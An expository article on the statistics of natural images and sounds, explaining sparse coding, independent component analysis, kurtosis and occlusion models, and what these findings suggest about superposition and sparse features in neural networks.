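# Sparse and independent components of natural images and sounds, and what they predict about neural network features

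## What sparse, heavy-tailed and independent mean

In photographs of the natural world, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and edges tend to continue along a line. Recordings of natural sound also have regularities. Researchers usually study these regularities in patches, which are small squares cut from an image or short windows cut from a sound. They treat each patch as a vector of numbers, so a square of 12 by 12 pixels becomes a vector of 144 brightness values. Two methods dominate the work. Sparse coding describes each patch with a few active elements from a learned set. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear transformation whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible.

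Both methods assume that natural images and sounds have many possible causes, only a few of which are present at once. Is this assumption right, and do artificial neural networks trained on images or sounds learn those causes?

Whether features are sparse and independent bears on how many a network can store. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations (the values of its units). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. With more features than that, some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This interference seldom occurs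 if features are rarely active together. The paper cited classical work on natural images to support the premise that features are rare, and its own toy networks used synthetic data with the rarity built in. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse coding poses much the same problem of recovering features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports that correlated features can help each other when they are active together. In small networks trained to compress records of which words occur in passages of text, "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". This benefit depends on correlation between features, not on the rarity that the usual argument for superposition assumes.

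### The linear model

Nearly all of this work starts from one equation, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, write as

x = As

Here x is the patch and s is a list of latent causes, unobserved variables assumed to contribute to the patch. Each column a_i of the matrix A is a basis function, the pattern that the latent cause s_i adds to the patch, so x = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + … + a_n s_n.

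The equation is close to literally true for sound. When two people speak in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices, and the task is to recover the separate voices. The equation is more of a convenience for images, because objects in a photograph hide one another instead of adding together.

If there are as many basis functions as pixels, and A has an inverse W, then s = Wx. Each row of W is a filter, and its dot product with the patch gives the value of one cause. Filters are easy to confuse with basis functions, but the two can look quite different. Hyvärinen and Oja use a two-pixel example with basis functions (2, 2) and (3, 1). Inverting the matrix gives (−0.25, 0.75) as the filter for the first cause. Its dot product is 1 with (2, 2) and 0 with (3, 1), so its output depends only on the first cause. Filters and basis functions have the same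 shapes only when the basis functions are orthogonal. If the set is overcomplete, with more basis functions than pixels, A has no inverse. Many different lists of causes then produce the same patch, and choosing among them requires a further rule. One such rule, used in sparse coding, is to prefer lists with little activity.

Even in the square case, the equation does not determine the basis functions and causes uniquely. Every patch stays the same if we double a basis function and halve its cause, flip the signs of both, or renumber the causes along with their basis functions. To fix the scale, each cause is given unit variance by convention.

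### Correlation, independence and whitening

Two variables are uncorrelated if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, or in symbols p(y_1, y_2) = p(y_1) p(y_2). Independence is a much stronger condition. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with probability 1/4 each. The two variables are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero. The average of y_1² y_2² is therefore 0, whereas independence would require 1/4.

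Multi-information measures how far a set of variables is from independence. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero only if they are independent. In the four-point example, the two variables are uncorrelated, but each has an entropy of 1.5 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so their multi-information is 1 bit.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses correlation alone. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Rescaling the data along these directions until every variance equals 1 whitens them: the components are now uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the covariance matrix of x is E D E^T, with the principal directions in E and their variances in D, then one whitening transformation is

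x' = E D^(−1/2) E^T x

Whitening the data roughly halves the number of unknowns in the mixing matrix. If the causes are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the matrix that mixes them into the whitened data must be orthogonal, that is, a rotation, possibly with a reflection. For a patch of 144 pixels, the number of unknowns falls from 20,736 to 10,296.

Correlations alone cannot identify the true causes. White data have an identity covariance matrix, which no rotation changes, so infinitely many sets of components are equally uncorrelated. If the causes are Gaussian, no other statistic can identify them either, because the density of a white Gaussian vector depends only on distance from the origin. The density is therefore the same after every rotation, and the components are always independent. The causes can be recovered only if at most one of them is Gaussian.

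For *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, Field (1987) photographed six scenes in England and Greece with no buildings or roads, and decomposed each image into gratings of different spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles across the picture). Amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the frequency, so power fell roughly as 1/f². Each octave, or doubling of frequency, therefore contained about the same energy, as expected if images have the same statistics at any viewing distance. In *The statistics of natural images*, Ruderman (1994) judged this scale invariance to be perhaps the most notable property of natural images.

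The spectrum records how strong each grating is but not its phase, which is the position of its peaks. Edges depend on phase, because at a step edge gratings of many frequencies line up at one place. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, point out that pairwise correlations determine only the power spectrum, so they don't capture this alignment. To illustrate, they measured the joint statistics of all pixel pairs within eight pixels of each other in a picture of squiggly lines. They then synthesized a new image with the same statistics, but the lines were gone. A second synthesis, which matched the joint distribution of whole 3-by-3 pixel blocks, brought back the local line structure.

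PCA fails in the same way. Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, also from 1996, shows that the principal components of 8-by-8 patches spread across the whole patch, and that most resemble no known receptive field in the visual cortex. Noise with the same amplitude spectrum and random phases gives components that look identical, so PCA does not use whatever distinguishes a photograph from such noise.

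### Excess kurtosis

To choose a rotation, one needs a statistic beyond correlation. The most common is excess kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian, positive for a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, and negative for a flat one. Some papers leave out the subtraction, so their value for a Gaussian is 3.

Take a source that is active with probability p, has a Gaussian value with variance v when active, and is exactly zero otherwise. Its variance is pv. The fourth moment of a Gaussian is 3v², so the fourth moment of the source is 3pv². Dividing by p²v² and subtracting 3 gives

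excess kurtosis = 3/p − 3

At p = 1 the source is an ordinary Gaussian and the formula gives 0. At p = 0.1 it gives 27, and at p = 0.01 it gives 297. The same calculation for other simple sources, all with mean zero, gives these values:

| Source | How often exactly zero | Limit on its size | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | never | yes | −1.2 |
| Gaussian | never | no | 0 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | never | no | 3 |
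| Gaussian when active, p = 0.5 | half the time | no | 3 |
| Plus or minus 1 when active, p = 0.1 | nine times in ten | yes | 7 |
| Gaussian when active, p = 0.1 | nine times in ten | no | 27 |

Mixing independent sources pushes the number towards zero. Let the sources have mean zero, unit variance and excess kurtoses k_1 to k_n, and let y = w_1 s_1 + … + w_n s_n, with weights whose squares sum to 1. Then y has unit variance too. Expand y^4 and take the average. Every term in which some source appears to the first power vanishes, because the sources are independent and have mean zero. What remains is w_i^4 (k_i + 3) for each source and 3 w_i² w_j² for each ordered pair of different sources. The parts without a k add up to 3 times the square of (w_1² + … + w_n²), which is 3. Subtracting 3 leaves

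excess kurtosis of y = w_1^4 k_1 + w_2^4 k_2 + … + w_n^4 k_n

When n independent sources with the same variance and excess kurtosis k are mixed equally, each has a weight of 1/√n and the mixture has an excess kurtosis of k/n. If k is 27, a mixture of ten sources has an excess kurtosis of 2.7, and a mixture of a hundred has 0.27.

The formula also shows how to find the missing rotation. When the sources all have the same positive k, the sum is largest when one weight is 1 or −1 and the others are zero. So if independent heavy-tailed causes produced the data, we can find one of them by whitening the data and searching for the direction of greatest kurtosis. But the search returns a best direction even if no independent causes exist.

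Kurtosis is also sensitive to outliers. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that its estimate may depend on a handful of observations in the tails. For example, one value ten standard deviations from the mean, in a sample of 10,000 Gaussian values, raises the estimate from 0 to about 0.9.

### Three properties that do not imply one another

People often use "sparse" for three different claims. The first is that a cause is rarely active, meaning it is zero or nearly zero on most patches. The second is that a cause is heavy-tailed, meaning values beyond any large threshold are more common than in a Gaussian of the same variance. The third is that the causes are independent of one another.

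A Laplace variable is heavy-tailed but not rarely active. It is never exactly zero, and it lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero only 13% of the time, compared with 8% for a Gaussian. Conversely, a source that is 1 or −1 on one patch in ten and zero otherwise is rarely active but has no long tail. The synthetic features of Elhage and colleagues are similar in that they are usually zero and never greater than 1.

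Excess kurtosis does not separate these cases, so a high value is consistent with rare activity but does not establish it. Any zero-mean source that is active on fewer than a third of patches has positive excess kurtosis, whatever the shape of its tails. A Gaussian source that is switched off half the time and a Laplace source that is never off both have an excess kurtosis of exactly 3.

Independence is a separate matter again. Independent uniform sources are neither rarely active nor heavy-tailed. Nor does rarity bring independence with it. Suppose two causes are each active on one patch in ten, with independent Gaussian values when active. If they switch on independently, both are active on one patch in a hundred. If they share a single switch, both are active on one patch in ten. Either way they are uncorrelated, and either way each has an excess kurtosis of 27. An equal mixture of the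 two has 13.5 in the first case, as the formula predicts. In the second it still has 27, and so does every other unit-length combination, so a search for the direction of greatest kurtosis finds no direction better than any other. (Changes of contrast from patch to patch can have a similar effect in real images.)

Superposition is affected greatly by whether causes become active independently or all together. If a hundred causes are each active on a tenth of patches, independently of one another, about ten are active on each patch, give or take three. If one switch controls all hundred, none are active on most patches and all are active on the rest, where every pair of overlapping directions interferes at once. The histogram of any single cause looks the same in both cases.

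### Barlow's hypothesis and Field's measurements

The idea that the senses exploit such statistics predates the measurements. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that sensory relays recode their input to reduce its redundancy while losing little information. Barlow defined redundancy as the fraction of a channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. In the chapter's simplified nerve, each fibre either fires or stays silent in each short time slot, and capacity is greatest when fibres fire in half the slots. Real fibres usually fire in fewer than half, so a relay that carries the same information with fewer impulses needs less capacity and leaves less of it unused. To reduce redundancy, a relay should therefore give the most common inputs the outputs with the fewest impulses.

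Barlow worked this out for two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, which allow 24 reversible codes. Suppose both inputs fire infrequently and B almost never fires without A. Silence on both inputs is then the most common state, so an economical code gives it no output impulses. B without A is the rarest state and gets two. The other two states get one impulse each, on different fibres, so one output fibre fires exactly when A and B differ. That fibre responds to a relation between the inputs, which can't be detected from either input alone.

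In the chapter, Barlow also speculated, for entertainment only, that at the highest level very few neurons, perhaps only one, might be active at any instant. If a million cells together produced ten impulses a second, each cell would fire about once a day. His hypothesis thus combined rare activity with low redundancy, which may be partly why later writers have so often treated them as one thing.

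In a 1987 study, Field measured sparseness by coding each image with an array of Gabor filters (sinusoidal gratings under a Gaussian window, so localized, oriented and tuned to a band of frequencies). Field varied the filters' bandwidth while keeping their total number roughly equal to the number of pixels, and measured the share of the total response variance that came from the few most active filters. That share depends on the image as well as the code. A picture of scattered dots takes only 1% of the coefficients in a code made of single pixels, but nearly all of them in a Fourier code. The Fourier code does better on a picture made of ten gratings, where it needs 10 coefficients out of 65,536 while the pixel code needs a large share of its pixels. For the natural images, with one possible exception, the variance was most concentrated at bandwidths between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves. Simple cells,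 the neurons of the primary visual cortex that respond to bars and edges at a particular place and orientation, have bandwidths in about that range.

Field argued that such a code did not reduce redundancy, since there were as many filters as pixels and they carried the same information. The code instead changed the redundancy's form, from relations among pixels to the lopsided response distribution of each filter. A later stage could exploit this by using only the strong responses. Field's disagreement with Barlow is partly about how to count a low firing rate, which Barlow treated as a smaller channel and Field as a predictable response.

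*What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) contrasts sparse distributed codes with the compact codes that PCA produces. In a compact code, the same few components carry most of the energy of every image, so the rest can be discarded. A sparse distributed code keeps all its units, which are equally likely to respond across the whole class of images, but only a few respond to any one image. Field proposed kurtosis as the signature of such a code. In 55 calibrated natural scenes, the kurtosis of the filter responses was highest when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cortical cells.

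This is good evidence that the responses of the right filters to natural images are strongly peaked. Six images were not enough to establish this, as Field said at the time, but the later set made the claim much firmer. However, kurtosis computed from the responses of single filters doesn't measure whether the filters respond together, so causes that switch on and off together would pass the test as easily as independent ones. Field had also chosen the family of filters in advance, with cortical cells in mind. Olshausen and Field later showed, with a learning algorithm published in 1996, that Gabor-like basis functions emerge from the patches themselves.

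## Sparse coding of natural image patches

In a 1996 letter to *Nature*, Olshausen and Field reversed Field's earlier procedure. They required the code to be sparse, left the shapes of the basis functions open, and looked at which shapes emerged.

### The cost function

The method adjusts both the basis functions in A and the values of the causes for each patch, which this literature calls coefficients. It minimizes

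E = |x − As|² + λ [g(s_1/σ) + g(s_2/σ) + … + g(s_n/σ)]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the pixels of the patch. The second term penalizes activity. The function g grows with the size of a coefficient, λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, and σ is a scaling constant.

To produce sparseness, the penalty must be higher for activity spread over many coefficients than for the same activity concentrated in a few. Olshausen and Field tried three such functions, which gave qualitatively similar results. The table compares them on two coefficients whose squares add up to 2, with the activity either shared equally or all in one coefficient. A squared penalty, included for comparison, is the same in both cases.

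| Penalty g(u) | Matching distribution | Cost of (1, 1) | Cost of (1.41, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² | Gaussian | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| absolute value of u | Laplace | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| log(1 + u²) | Cauchy | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| −e^(−u²) | none | −0.74 | −1.14 |

### Two loops

For each patch, an inner loop holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients. Every coefficient moves downhill on the cost until it settles, at a rate proportional to

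a_i·x − [(a_i·a_1) s_1 + … + (a_i·a_n) s_n] − (λ/2σ) g'(s_i/σ)

The first part is the dot product of the basis function with the patch, so the basis function acts as a filter. The part in brackets subtracts what the current reconstruction already contributes to that dot product. Basis functions with similar shapes therefore compete, with activity in one reducing the drive to the other. The last part pulls the coefficient towards zero. With the penalty log(1 + u²), this pull is strongest relative to the coefficient's size when the coefficient is small, so it shrinks weak responses almost to zero and leaves strong ones nearly unchanged.

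An outer loop changes the basis functions more slowly. After each batch of patches, every basis function takes a small step in the direction of

the average of s_i (x − As)

This is the reconstruction error, weighted by the coefficient and averaged over the batch. If the error tends to contain the same pattern whenever cause i is active, a_i moves towards that pattern.

With the two loops alone, the basis functions would grow without limit, because doubling every basis function and halving every coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the penalty. Loxley (2017), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, traces the problem to using only the most probable set of coefficients for each patch. Olshausen and Field avoided it by continually adjusting the length of each basis function so that all coefficients kept the same variance.

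### The penalty as a prior

In their workshop paper of the same year, Olshausen and Field gave the cost function a probabilistic reading, which they credited to George Harpur. Suppose that each patch is As plus independent Gaussian noise of variance v in every pixel. The probability of the patch, given the causes, is then proportional to exp(−|x − As|²/2v). Suppose also that, before anyone looks at the patch, each cause has a probability density proportional to exp(−β g(s_i/σ)), whatever the values of the others. Multiplying the two gives the probability of the causes given the patch, up to a constant. The negative logarithm of the product is

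|x − As|²/2v + β [g(s_1/σ) + … + g(s_n/σ)] + constant

Multiplying by 2v turns this into E, with λ = 2vβ. The inner loop therefore finds the most probable causes of the patch. A larger λ means noisier images or causes that are more often near zero.

On this reading, log(1 + u²) corresponds to a Cauchy distribution and the absolute value to a Laplace distribution, both heavy-tailed. The third penalty corresponds to no probability distribution, because exp(βe^(−u²)) levels off at 1 for large u instead of falling to zero, which would make the total probability infinite.

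The prior is also factorial, meaning that it is a product of one factor per cause. The penalty accordingly has a term for each coefficient and none for pairs of coefficients. Independence is thus an assumption of the method, and finding plausible basis functions does not confirm it. (Later measurements found strong dependence among the coefficients.)

If the model is treated as a description of how images arise, learning should maximize the probability of the patches. That requires averaging over all the coefficients that could have produced each patch, whereas the 1996 algorithm uses only the most probable ones. In *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) approximated this average by fitting a Gaussian around the most probable coefficients. This adds a term to the learning rule that makes it unnecessary to adjust the basis functions'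 lengths separately. They trained on 12-by-12 patches from the same ten photographs, once with a complete basis and once with twice as many functions. Nearly all the functions were again Gabor-like, so those shapes did not result from using only the most probable coefficients. A few of the weakest functions looked like checkerboards, which Lewicki and Olshausen suggested might reflect small-amplitude noise in the images.

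### Tests on known causes, then on photographs

Olshausen and Field first ran the algorithm on artificial images whose causes they knew. In one set, each pixel was active independently, with values from a two-sided exponential distribution. Another set used gratings that covered the whole patch, and a third used overlapping Gabor functions, which are localized and oriented. Starting from random basis functions, the algorithm recovered all three kinds of cause, so the edge-like features it finds in natural images are unlikely to be built in. But every artificial image was a sum of sparse causes, so the tests show only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

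For the main experiment, they used ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. They multiplied the amplitude at each spatial frequency f by f e^(−(f/f_0)^4), with f_0 set to 200 cycles per picture. The factor f cancels the 1/f fall in amplitude, which would otherwise let coarse structure dominate the squared error. The exponential factor removes the highest frequencies, where the square pixel grid causes artefacts. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16 patches with the penalty log(1 + u²), updating the functions after every 100 patches. The functions stabilized after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

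Apart from those tuned to low frequencies, nearly all the learned functions occupied a small part of the patch. They were oriented, and each covered a limited band of frequencies, with a mean bandwidth of 1.1 octaves (standard deviation 0.5). On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Simple cells have bandwidths of about 1.5 octaves, and their receptive fields (the patterns of places where light raises or lowers a cell's response) are about twice as long as they are wide. The learned functions were therefore somewhat stubbier. Physiologists often map receptive fields by flashing small spots, and Olshausen and Field did the equivalent with single pixels. The fields they obtained closely resembled the basis functions but covered a slightly smaller area.

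At a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance, the average entropy of a coefficient was 4.0 bits with the learned basis and 4.6 bits with the random starting basis. Kurtosis rose from 7.0 to 20. These are probably excess kurtosis values, because Olshausen and Field noted that even the random basis had positive kurtosis, and kurtosis is always positive unless 3 is subtracted.

They sought low entropy to make the coefficients more independent. If the code preserves the information in the image, the joint entropy stays the same, so lowering the entropies of the individual coefficients must make them less dependent. A drop of 0.6 bits in each of 192 coefficients comes to about 115 bits per patch. But they didn't measure the joint entropy, so this drop is only indirect evidence of greater independence.

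### How much of the sparseness comes from inference

Olshausen and Field attributed the positive kurtosis of the random basis to the inner loop, which makes coefficients sparse whatever the basis. With an orthonormal basis (perpendicular functions of unit length) and the absolute-value penalty, the best coefficient is the dot product of the basis function with the patch, moved towards zero by a fixed threshold, or exactly zero if the dot product's magnitude is below the threshold. If Gaussian noise replaces the images and the threshold is one standard deviation, about 68% of the coefficients become exactly zero, and the excess kurtosis of the coefficients is about 8.9, although the noise has none.

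High kurtosis in the inferred coefficients is therefore weak evidence about images. Comparing the two bases gives better evidence. Olshausen and Field used the same penalty before and after training, so the rise in kurtosis from 7.0 to 20 came from the shapes that the algorithm learned.

In *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, Rehn and Sommer (2006) trained the 1996 model with three times as many basis functions as input dimensions and measured kurtosis before and after the inner loop. The dot products of the basis functions with the patches had a kurtosis of 6.6, and the inferred coefficients had a kurtosis of 197.3. The dot products are already heavy-tailed, so natural images contribute some of the sparseness, but most of it appears only after the basis functions have competed with one another and the penalty has removed the weak responses.

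### More basis functions than dimensions

The set of 192 functions was overcomplete, even though each patch had 256 pixels, because filtering had removed much of the variation at high frequencies. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), put the number of independent dimensions left in such a patch at about 100, and described the earlier bases as overcomplete by a factor of about two. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, also defined overcompleteness relative to the effective dimension of the input.

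In that 1997 paper, Olshausen and Field also examined how overcompleteness affects the responses. Because the basis functions overlap, the penalty leaves active only those needed for a given patch, so the coefficients are no longer a linear function of the image. For example, suppose a patch has two pixels, the basis functions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and the penalty is the absolute value with a very small λ. The patch (1, 0) activates only the first function and the patch (0, 1) only the second. Their sum, (1, 1), activates only the third, because that takes a coefficient of 1.41, whereas the first two would need coefficients totaling 2. The third function's coefficient for the patch (1, 0) is zero, even though their dot product is 0.71. Olshausen and Field suggested that such effects could account for the weak departures from linearity that physiologists observe in simple cells.

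Rehn and Sommer compared the usual penalties, which limit the total amount of activity, with one that counts the nonzero coefficients. Their version adds a fixed penalty θ for each nonzero coefficient, whatever its size, to half the squared error. A single basis function of unit length with coefficient a can lower the halved error by at most a²/2. Including it lowers the total only if the size of a exceeds √(2θ), so coefficients are either exactly zero or clearly different from zero. Finding the best subset of basis functions is a hard combinatorial problem, which they solved approximately with a network of competing units. With 192 units for 8-by-8 patches, one setting left an average of 4.8 units active per patch. Discarding the small coefficients of a code with the usual penalty and refitting the rest gave worse reconstructions than their method at every level of sparseness they tried.

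On 16-by-16 patches, the counting penalty produced edge detectors, unoriented blobs and functions with many parallel stripes, while the log(1 + u²) penalty produced only edge detectors. The more varied set better matched recordings from 146 cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. This match is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems, because Rehn and Sommer chose θ for each model by how well the model fit those same recordings. However, their spot checks suggested that finer tuning would change little.

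This variety does not depend on the counting penalty. Olshausen and colleagues kept the absolute-value penalty and changed its strength and the number of basis functions. They began with 100 functions for the roughly 100 dimensions, trained on about a million patches from 50 photographs. About 20 functions were active on each patch, and the shapes clustered around a bandwidth of 1.5 octaves and an orientation bandwidth of 40 degrees. They then trained sets that were 2.5, 5 and 10 times overcomplete, training each size with 10%, 5% and 1% of the coefficients active. As either the number of functions or the sparseness increased, the single cluster broke up. The 1,024 functions in the largest and sparsest set fell into three families: long ridges, round blobs of several sizes, and gratings.

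Olshausen and colleagues thought the ridges might describe contours and the blobs might describe corners, junctions and the ends of lines. A blob becomes active only where it fits the patch better than the ridges that overlap it, so its coefficient doesn't behave like the output of a blob-shaped filter.

Reconstruction error across the nine sets ranged from about half of the image variance down to about 0.2%, depending on how many functions there were and how many could be active. Some of the change in shape may therefore reflect how much detail the code had to reproduce. *Highly overcomplete sparse coding* (Olshausen, 2013) partly addresses this concern by comparing sets at the same signal-to-noise ratio. The more varied sets, at close to ten times overcomplete, had a lower total of absolute coefficients. They were modestly better at removing noise from images, a more practical test.

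### How many causes the data support

In all these experiments the modeller chooses the number of basis functions. Berkes, Turner and Sahani, in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models* (2007), tried to infer it from the data. They reduced 9-by-9 patches to 36 dimensions and started with 108 basis functions, using a fitting method that shrinks unneeded functions to zero. Their prior was the Student-t distribution, a family that includes the Cauchy, and they varied the heaviness of its tails. The probability of the data rose steadily as the prior became sparser, but the number of surviving functions was only 1 to 1.3 times the number of dimensions. The same method recovered about the right number from artificial data generated by a model with twice as many causes as dimensions, so it could have found more functions in the photographs if more had been needed.

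In *Training sparse natural image models with a fast Gibbs sampler* (2012), Theis, Sohl-Dickstein and Bethge got a different result by changing the prior. With a fixed Laplace prior, their bases were also barely overcomplete. When they learned the distribution of each cause from the data, the model used three to four times as many basis functions as dimensions. The learned distributions were extremely sparse, with most values close to zero and occasional large ones.

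The extra functions contributed little. Theis and colleagues scored each model by the log-probability it gave to new 8-by-8 patches, where higher is better. The complete basis scored 1.25 bits per pixel, the twofold basis 1.36, the threefold 1.38 and the fourfold 1.39. A single elliptical distribution (one whose surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids), with mean brightness modelled separately, scored 1.41, even though it has no sparse independent causes.

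Natural patches favour sparse priors, and they probably favour a set with about twice as many basis functions as dimensions over a complete set. The evidence for any particular larger number is much weaker. A dictionary of 1,024 functions is a legitimate way to describe the patches, but the modeller chose its size, and its blobs and gratings appear only when the modeller uses many functions or allows few to be active. The same choice arises with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units of an overcomplete set.

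### Opaque objects do not add

All these models assume that causes add, but most objects are opaque and hide what is behind them. If a grey object of brightness 0.5 stands partly behind a white one of brightness 0.9, a camera records 0.9 where they overlap, not the sum of 1.4. A linear model with one basis function per object can reproduce this only with an extra cause that cancels the hidden part of the grey object. This extra cause corresponds to nothing in the scene, and it has to be active exactly when the two objects overlap, so it can't be independent of them.

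Heavy-tailed responses also do not show that the causes add. In the dead leaves model, opaque shapes of random size, position and shade fall on top of one another until they cover the picture, like leaves on the ground. If each leaf has one uniform shade, drawn independently from a Gaussian, the difference between two neighbouring pixels is exactly zero when both lie on the same leaf and Gaussian when they lie on different leaves. A Gaussian source that switches on and off has the same distribution. If one neighbouring pair in ten falls on different leaves, the difference has an excess kurtosis of 27. Opaque objects can therefore be expected to produce strongly peaked filter responses even without sparse additive causes.

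*Occlusive Components Analysis* (Lücke, Turner and colleagues, 2009) built occlusion into the model. One set of hidden variables specifies which objects are present, and another specifies their depth order, which determines which object is visible where they overlap. Exact learning is intractable (five objects can be stacked in 120 orders), but approximations become practical if each image contains only a few objects on average. Learning therefore depends on sparseness here too, even though the components do not add together. Henniges, Turner and colleagues (2014) tested the approach on images of overlapping coloured bars and on more realistic data. It recovered the objects, the noise level and the average number of objects per image.

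Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke (2013) made the most direct comparison on photographs in *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* Their two models differed only in how causes combine, one by addition and the other by a rule that mimics occlusion. They estimated each model's basis functions, sparseness and noise from the data, which removed much of the freedom in modelling choices that complicates the earlier comparisons. Both models learned many Gabor-like functions, but their basis functions differed significantly overall, and the occlusive model used far fewer active causes per patch.

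The components in that occlusive model could only be present or absent. *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* describes a version in which each component has some probability of being exactly zero and otherwise varies in strength. Each pixel takes the largest value that any active component gives it, so a single component determines the pixel and the model needs no depth order. The experiment used 500 components and 50,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

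Whether a model adds causes together or lets them occlude one another thus has relatively little effect on the Gabor-like shapes it learns. The choice does change the estimate of how many causes are active at once, which matters more for superposition than the shapes do.

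## Independent component analysis of natural scenes

Sparse coding only assumes that the causes are independent, whereas Bell and Sejnowski (1997) made independence the objective in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*. They kept the equation x = As, assumed as many causes as pixels, and searched for a square matrix W whose outputs u = Wx are as independent as possible. If edge detectors result from redundancy reduction, as Barlow believed, the rows of W should look like edge detectors.

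### Infomax

The infomax method maximizes the information that a network's outputs carry about its inputs. Without noise, this is the same as maximizing the entropy of the outputs. Each output first passes through a logistic squashing function, y = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which confines it to values between 0 and 1 so that the entropy can't grow without limit as the weights grow.

Bell and Sejnowski's *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation* begins with a single input and a single output, y. The entropy of y is highest when its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the weight on the input is too small, y stays near 0.5, and if it is too large, y is nearly always close to 0 or 1. The best weight puts the steep part of the input-output curve where inputs are most common.

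With two outputs, the joint entropy is

H(y_1, y_2) = H(y_1) + H(y_2) − I(y_1, y_2)

where I is the mutual information, which for two variables is the same as the multi-information. Raising the joint entropy therefore tends to lower the dependence between the outputs, although a gain in the separate entropies could outweigh a rise in I. No such conflict arises if the squashing function is the cumulative distribution of the causes. Each cause then gives a perfectly even y, so the separate entropies are already at their maximum when I is zero.

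The entropy of the squashed outputs is the entropy of the patches plus the average logarithm of the factor by which the network stretches volume:

H(y) = H(x) + log|det W| + average of [log y_1(1 − y_1) + … + log y_n(1 − y_n)]

Here y(1 − y) is the slope of the logistic curve. H(x) depends only on the images. The determinant term falls to minus infinity if two filters become identical, so it keeps the filters different. The last term discourages large outputs, where the curve is nearly flat.

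Following the gradient of this expression requires inverting W at every step. Amari, Cichocki and Yang (1995), in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, used what they call the natural gradient, which here means multiplying the ordinary gradient by W^T W. The update becomes

change in W ∝ [I + (1 − 2y)u^T] W

where I is now the identity matrix. This removes the inverse, and Bell and Sejnowski report that it converges several orders of magnitude faster on data that nobody has whitened. Learning stops when the average of (2y_i − 1)u_j is 0 for every pair of different outputs and 1 when i = j. Since 2y − 1 equals tanh(u/2), whose series contains u, u³, u⁵ and so on, the condition involves higher-order statistics as well as correlations. Independent outputs with mean zero satisfy it, but outputs can satisfy it without being independent.

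The method works well when the linear model is true. Bell and Sejnowski digitally mixed five speech recordings with random weights, making each mixture incomprehensible. After about 500,000 presentations, an average of 95% of each output came from a single recording, and the rest was inaudible. The algorithm also succeeded in all their other tests, which used two to ten signals.

### The prior hidden in the squashing function

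Apart from the constant H(x), the expression for H(y) is also the average log-probability of the patches under a model whose causes are independent and each have the density y(1 − y). Choosing a squashing function therefore amounts to choosing a prior for the causes. For the logistic curve, this density has tails that fall off like e^(−|u|) and an excess kurtosis of 1.2. *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub Gaussian and Super Gaussian Sources* (1997) credits Pearlmutter and Parra with deriving the same learning rule from maximum likelihood.

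To see what this prior does, suppose the data are white and W can only rotate them, which keeps the determinant constant. For large outputs, −log y(1 − y) is close to the absolute value of u, so the best rotation is roughly the one with the smallest average magnitude. At unit variance, the average magnitude is 0.71 for a Laplace variable, 0.80 for a Gaussian and 0.87 for a uniform variable. Mixing sources moves it towards 0.80 (an equal mixture of two uniform sources has 0.82), so separating Laplace sources lowers it and separating uniform sources raises it. Logistic infomax can therefore recover heavy-tailed sources but tends to leave flat ones mixed. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledged this limitation and noted that an algorithm that did not assume heavy-tailed sources would find a few components with negative excess kurtosis.

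### Comon's condition

ICA can return an answer for any data. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, proved when that answer is correct. If the data are a linear mixture of independent causes, at most one of which is Gaussian, then independence determines the mixing matrix up to the order and scale of its columns (summarized in *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*). Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, note that this condition applies only if there are no more causes than observations, and give a necessary and sufficient condition for the overcomplete case.

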